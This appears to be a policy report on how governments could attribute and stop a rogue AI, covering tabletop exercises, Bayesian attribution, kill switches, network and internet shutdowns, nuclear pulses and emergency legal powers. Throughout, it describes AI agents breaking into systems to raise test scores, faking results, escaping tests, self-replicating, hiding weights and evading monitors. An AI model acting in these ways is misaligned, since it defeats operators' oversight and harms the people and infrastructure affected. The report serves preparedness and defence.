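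In every run, participants' advice in the first turn depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was an uncontrolled AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

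Participants considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly send forces to confront China while asking it to help secure the world's computer networks. Choosing the wrong response could also rule out the right one later, because China would be unlikely to share information about its networks with a country that had just mobilised against it.

Participants did find some no-regret measures, meaning steps worth taking whoever was responsible:

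- Strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, especially communications and command.
- Isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised.
- Plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

These measures can still be disruptive. Isolating a data centre, for example, interrupts every service that runs there. But a government that has prepared such measures can do something useful in the first week without accusing anyone.

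Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. They wanted to know which machines they could shut down without shutting down everything, and how such a shutdown would affect the economy. They wanted ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis.

In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack the AI but was unsure how. Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the AI had spread so far. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

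Participants asked for a team that could quickly study an AI model, find out where it came from and judge whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. They also wanted to set up a private channel with China, before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI.

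### What the exercise can support

The exercise is good evidence that attribution would dominate the early discussion, because the issue came up in all four runs. It is much weaker evidence about what a real government would decide. The four groups had only 50 participants in total, 33 of them analysts from RAND or other research organisations. One group had 11 analysts and one official, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials.

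The scenario also answers the hardest question, who is responsible, for the participants. After a week, they learn for certain that it is an uncontrolled AI, so the exercise could not test whether investigators would reach that conclusion or whether leaders would believe it. Participants also could not discover in the second turn that China had been responsible after all. The scenario assumes that the AI has already spread worldwide, so a response looks less hopeful than it might against a smaller outbreak.

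Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs, and RAND analysts used their notes to judge which issues had mattered most. They plan further runs in which participants may have better tools for attribution. Comparing those runs with the first four could help show how much such tools would change officials' decisions.

### What investigators would have to establish

After an ordinary cyberattack, investigators look for the people behind it. After an attack by AI agents, they have three separate questions to answer: which model the agents use, who is running them, and whether that person or government intended the attack. Identifying the model may not help much in finding who is running it, since anyone can download a model with published weights. Even if the agents are running in a state's own data centre, the state may not have ordered the attack.

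Investigators can best judge intent if they have the agents' instructions and written reasoning. OpenAI gave outside researchers access to this material after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data after serious incidents. A government suspected of an attack is unlikely to allow such access, so its accusers would have to rely on indirect evidence.

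### An attribution example

Suppose a cyberattack has shut down a country's power grid. The numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing any detailed evidence, officials think there is a 70 per cent chance that a hostile state is responsible, a 25 per cent chance that criminals are, and a 5 per cent chance that an uncontrolled AI is. They then learn that the attack has also damaged the main suspect's own grid and that nobody has made any demands. They judge this evidence to be ten times as likely if an uncontrolled AI is responsible as if a hostile state or criminals are.

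To update their estimate for each suspect, the officials use Bayes' rule:

new chance = (old chance × chance of the evidence if that suspect did it) / (sum of these products for all suspects)

| Suspect | Old chance | Chance of the evidence | Product | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile state** | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 48% |
| **Criminals** | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 17% |
| **Uncontrolled AI** | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 34% |

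The new chances add up to 99 per cent because of rounding. The evidence has made an uncontrolled AI almost seven times as likely as before, but a hostile state is still the leading suspect. The evidence would have to be more than 14 times as likely under the AI explanation as under the others to make the AI the leading suspect, and more than 19 times as likely to raise the AI's chance above 50 per cent.

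A government could mistake the leading suspect for the culprit. There is a 52 per cent chance that no hostile state was responsible, so retaliating against one would more likely than not hit the wrong party. Which suspect ranks first also depends on how officials group them. If the original 70 per cent consisted of 40 per cent for one rival, 20 per cent for a second and 10 per cent for all other states, the same evidence would leave the first rival at 28 per cent, behind the uncontrolled AI at 34 per cent.

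A government might also retaliate while fully aware of these odds. Let p be the chance that the state is responsible, B the benefit of hitting back if it is, and C the cost of hitting back if it is not. Retaliation looks worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

At p = 48 per cent, B only has to be slightly larger than C. Leaders who expect a second attack within days may believe that retaliation would prevent it, which makes B very large. Participants in RAND's exercise also leaned towards retaliation when they feared more attacks. A government is also likely to have military plans for a hostile state but none for an uncontrolled AI, so it would have a response ready if it blamed a state.

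A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the chance of an uncontrolled AI to about 84 per cent. But two clues from the same computer log may share the same error. Nobody has good data for the figure of ten, because no uncontrolled AI has attacked a power grid. The calculation is most useful for showing officials which assumption they disagree about.

### Attacks in disguise

The evidence in the example is useful only if a state would rarely leave it. A state that wants to hide its role could damage some of its own equipment and make no demands. Suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance that the state would do this, and that its imitation would produce the evidence as often as a real uncontrolled AI would. The chance of seeing the evidence if a state is responsible then rises from 5 to 14 per cent:

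0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

With that one change, the probability that a state is responsible is 72 per cent, and the probability that an uncontrolled AI is responsible is 18 per cent. Even a modest chance that the evidence was faked removes most of the support it seemed to give the AI explanation.

A rogue AI could make a state look guilty of its attack. Hackers have framed another country before, as in the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, and Mythos 5 has invented people to support a deception. If a rogue AI set two governments against each other, fewer people would be looking for it. But no AI is publicly known to have framed a state, and doing so would require a good understanding of how intelligence agencies reach their conclusions.

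Investigators can avoid being misled by giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. An attacker can easily copy another group's code or route an attack through another country, but would find it much harder to forge matching records at several unrelated companies or to fool a spy who knew about the plan before the attack. Defenders could also keep some of their own logs on machines that the main network cannot alter.

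### False claims of lost control

A state caught attacking another could claim that its AI had escaped. The claim might delay retaliation, divide the victim's allies and even win the attacker offers of help. It would be hard to disprove, since real AI agents have escaped from tests without their developer noticing. States have used simpler lies to deny responsibility before. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin denied that the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were Russian, but the following month he acknowledged that Russian troops had been there.

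A state's claim that it has no control over an AI could also be true but misleading, if the state deliberately released the AI knowing that it could not recall it.

The timing of a government's claim provides some evidence of whether it is true. A government that warns other countries before anyone has traced the attack is more believable than one that confesses after investigators have found its servers. The government could also make its claim more believable by handing over the model weights and the agents' logs, switching off its own data centres, or letting foreign experts inspect them. If it were behind the attack, these steps would weaken the attack and reveal how it worked.

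An honest government might still refuse, because the weights could be among its most valuable military secrets and its enemies could use the logs to find weaknesses in its defences. Refusal is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the claim is false.

Victims also have to consider how their response will affect the next case. Attackers will learn to falsely claim that they lost control of an AI if victims always excuse states that say so. But if victims always retaliate, a government that really has lost control will be tempted to hide it, depriving other countries of early warning. One compromise would be to make the state pay for the damage whether or not it lost control, but treat it far more leniently if it reports the escape early and helps stop the AI.

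The victim can demand that a state stop the attack, or hand over whatever would help others stop it, before knowing whether that state still controls the AI. A state that has lost control can still provide the weights, the logs and the engineers who built the AI.

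## Ways to stop a rogue AI

Defenders can switch off a rogue AI's copies, or cut off the computers, networks and electricity the copies need. The options range from cancelling one agent's passwords to exploding nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics on the ground. Local options are quick and fairly cheap, but they only work while the AI is in a few known places. The global options are slow, dangerous or speculative, and nobody has tried any of them against an AI.

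### Cancelling access and isolating networks

The quickest way to limit an agent is to cancel the passwords or digital keys it needs to use most other software. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a tool called Agent Kill Switch for this purpose. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

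But people can only cancel the keys they know about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that agents have already obtained keys and accounts their operators didn't know about.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent has stopped, so someone has to check whether it did.

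The agent's software and the AI model behind it may also run on different machines. In August 2026 the UK National Cyber Security Centre said organisations may need to stop an agent's software, cut its network access, and cut its link to the computers running the model. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

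If cancelling keys fails, an organisation can disconnect the affected part of its network. The AI may keep running on the machines in that part, but it can no longer reach machines outside it. Disconnecting it also stops every legitimate service that depends on those machines.

These measures work quickly only if people decide quickly to use them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the test in June unless they could show that the alert they set aside was false.

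OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is the company's own judgement in hindsight. Its eventual goal is for severe incidents to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

An automatic shutdown would work only if the monitor noticed the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic had designed the attacks specially, so the results do not show how often its monitoring would miss everyday misbehaviour.

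### Shutting down a data centre

A developer can stop the copies of a model that run on its own computers, as OpenAI did in July. This may hurt customers who did nothing wrong. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt other companies' work overnight.

The developer cannot stop copies of its model that run on other people's machines. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. It sends the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the agent or its hardware, so the next party able to switch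 it off is the data centre's operator.

If the operator refuses or cannot be reached, the authorities could try to cut the data centre's network links or its electricity. It may be connected through many companies, and one missed link would leave the AI online. Cutting grid power may have no immediate effect, because large data centres usually have batteries and generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

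Cutting power would probably be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on hardware that people can identify. It would probably fail if the AI could move to other computers faster than people could find it and order a shutdown. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more sites to search, and they are smaller and harder to spot.

A capable AI could also try to make several of these measures fail together. It might deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or tamper with the systems that would carry out the order. Planners should therefore not assume that the six safeguards will fail independently.

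Special chips could let the authorities stop computers without entering the building. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they need better protection against tampering. Countries would also have to agree to put the technology in all the most advanced AI chips, and it would not help with older chips made without it.

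### Separating a country's network

A government could cut its country's links to the rest of the internet to keep out copies of the AI running abroad. Governments have already done this to suppress protests. In January 2011 Egypt ordered its internet companies to shut down, and most of the country was offline for about five days. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed connected for about three days after the others went offline.

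Iran cut off most access to foreign websites for about a week in November 2019, while many domestic services kept working. A country can therefore reduce the disruption from disconnecting from the global internet if its essential services run on computers within its borders. Few countries have prepared to disconnect, and many companies rely on foreign cloud providers.

Separation would be most useful against an adversary-built AI that attacks from its maker's own data centres. It would do little to stop copies already inside the country, which could keep spreading through domestic networks.

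### Circuit breakers and escalation

Officials would need a way to decide which measure an incident justifies. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they interrupt. He also distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI is working against people.

| Class | What the response interrupts | For an accident | For an AI that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | At most one data centre | Automatic stops, sandboxes and points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems and AI tools sent against the rogue AI |
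| **1** | Some networks, data centres or robots | Emergency shutdowns of AI across whole sectors, and separation of national networks | Broad network shutdowns, denial of computing power and an international response |
| **2** | Power, production and other essential services on a wide scale | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic damage |

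Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. For example, thousands of AI agents buying electricity might react to one another so quickly that they exhaust the supply. Breaking the connection between them would end the problem because none of them is trying to defeat the people in charge. Stock exchanges, nuclear reactors and power grids already have automatic stops of this kind. Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker should disconnect the system if someone disables the breaker.

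An AI that resists will adapt to each measure, so he recommends stepwise escalation, an idea from Cold War nuclear strategy. Officials would start with narrow measures and move to broader ones, with more senior approval at each step. They would keep each measure in place until they confirm that the AI is no longer a threat.

However, a slow escalation gives the AI time to prepare for the next step. If the AI has only just escaped and still depends on a few computers, starting with a broader measure might do less damage overall.

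Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show how hard this could be. They were only trying to get a good test score, but they set up a new message board after OpenAI took the first one offline. OpenAI had treated the problem as a fault to fix before restarting, as people normally do when they reset a circuit breaker.

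He also suggests that officials should use a class of response only when the incident's damage is about as great as the response's would be. This guards against overreaction, but it could make officials wait too long. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $250 billion. An AI has done $1 billion of damage so far, and the total doubles every three days. The damage would take 24 days to pass the threshold, and by then the AI might be in many more places.

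Officials could instead compare the cost of the response with the damage it would prevent. They would act if:

s × H > C

Here s is the chance that the response works, H is the further damage expected without it, and C is the cost of the response. If the AI would otherwise do another $1 trillion of damage, and the shutdown had a 40 per cent chance of preventing it, the expected benefit would be $400 billion. That would justify the $250 billion shutdown on the first day. But this rule depends on a forecast of H, and officials who overestimated it could shut down the country needlessly.

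Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, again because of the risk of false alarms. He thinks they might be suitable if the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond, provided the threshold is extreme.

Countries may rate the severity of AI incidents on different scales. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's official guidelines for incidents involving generative AI have four levels of severity. Two governments planning a joint response would first have to agree on how their levels correspond.

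### Why containment only buys time

Gruetzemacher argues that a rogue AI can start again if containment is lifted while any copies survive. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when leftover keys and code let later agents back in.

The earlier growth example shows how much time a partial clean-up might buy. In that example, the number of copies grows by 1 per cent an hour when nobody shuts any down. If a share u of the copies survives the clean-up, the number of hours before the AI returns to its former size is:

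t = ln(1 / u) / ln(1.01)

| Copies removed | Time before the AI returns to its former size |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 10 days |
| 99% | About 19 days |
| 99.9% | About 29 days |
| 100% | Never, unless someone releases it again |

Each tenfold reduction in the number of survivors delays the AI by only about ten more days. The delay would still be useful if defenders spent it repairing the weaknesses that the AI had used to spread, because the AI would then grow more slowly.

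A copy of an AI can survive without running. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides its weights across many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when people begin to relax containment. This would take long-term planning and access to a great many devices, and no AI is publicly known to have done it.

To reduce the danger, operators could restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" and examine them before reconnecting them. They could also leave networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher considers replacement the safest option but doubts that governments would choose it unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's existence.

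### Nuclear pulses

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened an imminent catastrophe. It covers only technical measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, so it leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

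Vermeer's most destructive option uses the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space, which creates sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. In July 1962, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Vermeer asks whether such pulses could destroy the electronics a rogue AI runs on.

The pulses would have to damage enough of the right equipment, and nobody can be sure that they would. A metal-clad building without windows weakens a pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be shielded about as well. Long power lines are more exposed, so the attack might damage the electricity supply more than the AI's computers.

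The United States would also need enough suitable weapons. One burst strongly affects about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of South Korea. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 bursts

Covering all of it would take about 1,500. A small set of known targets would need far fewer, but Vermeer notes that people who know where the AI is can cut the power there with much less damage.

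The attack would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people. Hospitals, telephones and water systems could fail, and defenders would lose computers they needed to fight the AI. Copies of the AI on shielded machines might survive, and it might restore others from backups.

The option also assumes that other nuclear powers would not retaliate, though the explosions would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. The United States could seek their agreement first. But governments willing to accept nuclear explosions over their territory would probably also agree to switch off their own data centres, which would be far safer. Vermeer concludes that nuclear pulses may not be a viable option.

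### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI's copies to spread and coordinate, but it would also disrupt payments, public safety services and the control of critical infrastructure. The internet has no central off switch, so Vermeer examines three systems it depends on: routing, domain names and physical connections.

**Routing** directs data from one network to another. A limited number of very large companies connect most of the smaller networks, and if nearly all of these companies stopped carrying traffic, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to control them all at once, but most are probably outside the country. Controlling only the American companies might cut the United States off from everyone else. The shutdown would also work only if the AI could not find routes through smaller networks, which Vermeer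 considers unrealistic for a highly capable AI.

**The domain name system** translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this might be the easier system to shut down, because all twelve are in the United States or friendly countries. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so it could take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses would not need the names, so the shutdown would probably disrupt people more than the AI.

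Cutting **physical connections** would be harder for an AI to work around. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. A few exchange points carry a very large share of the traffic, so disconnecting them would slow the internet considerably. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every country. Satellites and private links could still carry some data.

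Slowing the internet through a partial shutdown might considerably delay an AI's spread without stopping its copies from working together. The largest model in the Palisade replication tests was about 119 gigabytes. Sending a copy takes about 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, but more than 26 hours at 10 megabits per second. Short messages between existing copies would still arrive almost at once.

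None of these approaches removes the AI. People would still have to clear it from millions of computers and organise that work without the internet.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of AI tool that could follow a rogue AI from one computer to another. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

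Both tools would have to be good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they could be if someone has already built a rogue AI with that ability. Digital vermin would also have to change themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. A built-in off switch would let people get rid of the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

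A hunter/killer AI would have to defeat the rogue AI while staying under human control. Vermeer is unsure whether this is possible. If the hunter/killer AI has to wait for human approval, the less restricted rogue AI may outpace it. But if people give it the same freedom as the rogue AI, they may end up with two AIs they cannot control.

The hunter/killer could use whole data centres openly, whereas the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered stolen machines. If more computing power makes an AI more capable, this advantage could compensate for the limits that people place on the hunter/killer.

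A much simpler precedent for such a tool is Welchia, a computer worm that spread through Windows computers in August 2003. It deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both worms used. It contained no AI, and its author had programmed it to delete itself later. Although it was apparently meant to help, Welchia created so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps.

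Vermeer suggests combining his options. In his example, AI tools attack the rogue AI first, an internet shutdown then limits its spread, and nuclear electromagnetic pulses remain a last resort. Gruetzemacher would use the AI tools mainly after containment, because they cannot cut off an AI's power or network access as directly as a shutdown can. Containing the rogue AI first gives it less time to spread while the tools search for it. But once the network was down, people might have to install the tools separately on each isolated system.

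### The options compared

The table combines the findings of Vermeer and of Colgan and colleagues with rough estimates of speed. The times begin when someone with the necessary authority gives the order.

| Option | Speed | Reach | Collateral damage | Foreign consent | Contains or eradicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancelling access** | Minutes | One agent or organisation | Usually small | Not needed | Contains |
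| **Isolating a network** | Minutes to hours | One organisation | Services on that network stop | Not needed at home | Contains |
| **Shutting down a data centre** | Minutes if the operator helps, perhaps days if not | One site | Its customers lose service | Needed for sites abroad | Stops the copies there, but stored files may survive |
| **National network separation** | Hours to days | One country | Severe for trade and online services | Not needed | Contains |
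| **Worldwide internet shutdown** | A day or longer | Most countries, with gaps | Very severe | Needed in practice | Contains |
| **AI against AI** | Unknown | Possibly worldwide | Unknown, and could include a second rogue AI | Not needed for release, but the tools would enter foreign computers | Digital vermin contain, and a hunter/killer might eradicate |
| **Nuclear pulses** | Probably hours or longer | Areas below the bursts | Catastrophic | Needed to reduce the risk of retaliation | Might eradicate copies on machines they destroy |

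The less drastic measures generally need less agreement, but none of them removes an AI that has stored copies elsewhere. The hunter/killer AI is the only targeted way to eradicate a widespread AI, and nobody has shown that it would work.

### Acting before the AI spreads

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should coordinate and plan beforehand because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably insufficient. Vermeer therefore considers it extremely important to prevent such a crisis.

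His first conclusion is convincing for the case he studied, since each option needs several doubtful things to be true at once. It says much less about an AI that is still in a few places. Suppose that defenders have a 95 per cent chance of shutting down each site in time, and that success at one site does not affect the others. They have to stop the AI at all n sites, so:

chance of stopping it everywhere = 0.95ⁿ

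The chance is 95 per cent with one site, about 60 per cent with 10 and 0.6 per cent with 100. A local measure that is a good plan on the first day could therefore be almost useless a few weeks later if the AI has spread to many more sites.

Nobody knows how much time defenders would have. The Palisade model reached four countries in less than three hours, but its targets were easy, and spreading through real networks could take much longer.

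Vermeer's second conclusion is sensible, but his paper tests only what the United States could do alone. It shows that acting alone would probably fail, but not that coordination would succeed. Countries that planned together could at least shut down suspect data centres at the same time. Joint planning would help less if a hostile state had released the AI on purpose and was protecting the copies on its territory.

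If there is no reliable way to stop a rogue AI after it has spread worldwide, prevention deserves priority. But one country's safety rules cannot stop another from building an AI as a weapon, and the incidents of 2026 show that careful developers can also lose control of agents for a time. Fast local shutdowns therefore also deserve investment, because they could stop a rogue AI before it spreads that far.

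## Emergency plans, legal powers and backup systems

A government can act quickly against a rogue AI only if it has already settled who may order a shutdown and on what legal basis, and if the country can cope without the systems that are shut down. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise concludes from several studies of advanced AI that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. By December 2026, several governments had laws or guidance on reporting AI incidents but had done much less to prepare for stopping an AI. The main arrangements in Washington and between the United States and China were only a few months old.

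### What a plan contains

A plan needs triggers, the events that put it into effect. Good triggers are events that people can check quickly, such as a model running on computers its developer does not control, or agents returning after the developer has shut them out. If a trigger depends on what the AI wants, people could argue for days about whether it has been met.

The plan must also name who decides. Under Gruetzemacher's stepwise escalation, only the highest political leaders could order a power shutdown. Those leaders may be hard to reach if the AI has disrupted communications, so he suggests that infrastructure operators may need a standing instruction for that case.

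Another solution is to let any three of five named officials give the order. The table compares this rule with two others, on the assumption that each official is reachable 80 per cent of the time and has a 10 per cent chance of believing an alarm fabricated by an AI.

| Who must approve | Chance of reaching enough officials | Chance that a fabricated alarm fools enough of them |
|---|---|---|
| **One named official** | 80% | 10% |
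| **All of three named officials** | 51% | 0.1% |
| **Any three of five** | 94% | 0.9% |

The numbers are invented and apply only if the officials judge independently. If all five rely on the same false briefing, they may be as easy to fool as one person.

Most of the equipment belongs to private companies, so officials also need legal authority over developers, cloud hosts, banks and electricity companies. Lawyers can draft the orders in advance and settle who will compensate a company for a shutdown.

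Contact lists should name a deputy for every person and be available on paper. They would need to cover AI developers and foreign governments as well as domestic agencies. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days investigating the same break-in separately because neither knew the other was involved.

Public messages also need to be drafted in advance, including one that withdraws a false alarm. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a phone alert warning people of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm.

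Rehearsals show whether these arrangements work. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends regular exercises that include companies and non-profit organisations, and a formal review after every real incident. It also calls for AI companies to help update the US government's playbooks for cyber incidents. Discussion exercises such as RAND's Robot Insurgency test people's decisions, but they cannot show whether switches and backup communications work. To test those, staff would have to disconnect real equipment and reach one another without their usual phones.

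Finally, a plan needs conditions for switching systems back on. Gruetzemacher suggests that restarting a power plant after an emergency shutdown should require two people to authenticate themselves physically. If officials stopped an AI by cutting the power, they could disconnect the networks before restoring power, so that any surviving copies stay isolated.

A quiet period is weak evidence that the AI has gone, so it cannot replace checks on the machines themselves. If a surviving copy had a 20 per cent chance of revealing itself each day, it would have only about a 4 per cent chance of staying hidden for 14 days. But if it was trying to hide and the daily chance was 2 per cent, its chance of staying hidden that long would be about 75 per cent.

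### A duty to report and a power to intervene

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security, according to Zhang and colleagues. The list names areas for monitoring and prevention but does not explain how to stop an AI.

In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued more detailed emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. These follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They sort incidents into ten categories and recommend automated real-time monitoring. Zhang and colleagues think the prevention phase is still underdeveloped. They want China to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures that apply when a model becomes dangerous enough.

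Elsewhere, most new rules for AI developers are about reporting, which gives the authorities information but not the power to order someone to stop or change a system. The table lists the main examples of reporting duties and powers to intervene. The deadlines for New York and the EU and California's 24-hour limit come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report, and how soon | Power to intervene |
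|---|---|---|
| **California** (Senate Bill 53) | AI developers, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and otherwise within 15 days | None in this law |
| **New York** (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | AI developers, within 72 hours | None in this law |
| **European Union** | Developers of the most capable models, within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. |
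| **Australia** | Owners of critical infrastructure, within 12 hours for the most serious cyber incidents | The government can give these owners orders and, as a last resort, have its cyber agency step in. |
| **United Kingdom** | Operators of essential services, for serious cyber incidents | Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations. |
| **China** | Network operators, for serious cyber incidents | The central government can approve temporary limits on communications in a region. |
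| **United States** (federal) | No general duty on AI developers | The president has emergency powers over electricity and communications. |

The EU's deadlines come from its code of practice. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show in another way that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

These deadlines are long compared with how fast an AI might spread. If the number of copies of an AI grew by 1 per cent an hour, as in the earlier example, there would be about 1.3 times as many after 24 hours, twice as many after 72 hours and 36 times as many after 15 days.

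Some serious incidents do not have to be reported. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a report of a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

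Reporting duties for the largest developers also fail to cover people who run published models themselves. A June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this experiment and calls for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that California's choices in carrying out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

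### What the powers could do

Most existing powers to intervene come from laws written before rogue AI was a concern. In the United States, the energy secretary can order electricity companies to protect or restore the grid if the president declares a grid security emergency. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. The emergency can arise from a "malicious act" carried out through electronic communications. If an AI attacked the grid without anyone ordering it to, lawyers might have to argue during a blackout about whether the attack counted as a malicious act.

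An older communications law lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. It is unclear how far that power extends to data centres.

Britain has no law aimed at the developers of the most advanced AI, but its Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 defines an emergency broadly, partly by its effects, including disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. Ministers would therefore not have to establish who or what was behind an attack before acting.

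Australia's law is unusually direct because it lets the government's cyber agency work on a private company's systems if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with a serious incident. But the law covers only infrastructure in Australia. When an OpenAI agent entered the country's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, the government could have protected the portal but had no way to switch off OpenAI's computers abroad. The government also didn't know about the breach until OpenAI reported it 84 days later, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

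The EU's power to recall a model is the closest that any law written for AI comes to a shutdown power. It would work best against a model that its developer runs for customers, since a recall cannot delete downloaded copies.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

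On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. His duties include developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The force is also meant to consult AI developers, consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

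The force's first test was an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model had been practising on a copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm.

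The Super Intelligence Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But its charter only proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that companies are responsible if their products hack websites, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force was considering mandatory reporting.

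The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked a presidential science council to study three areas of risk, including the control of models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, took charge of designing the reporting process. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists committees on reporting and response, on protecting critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement.

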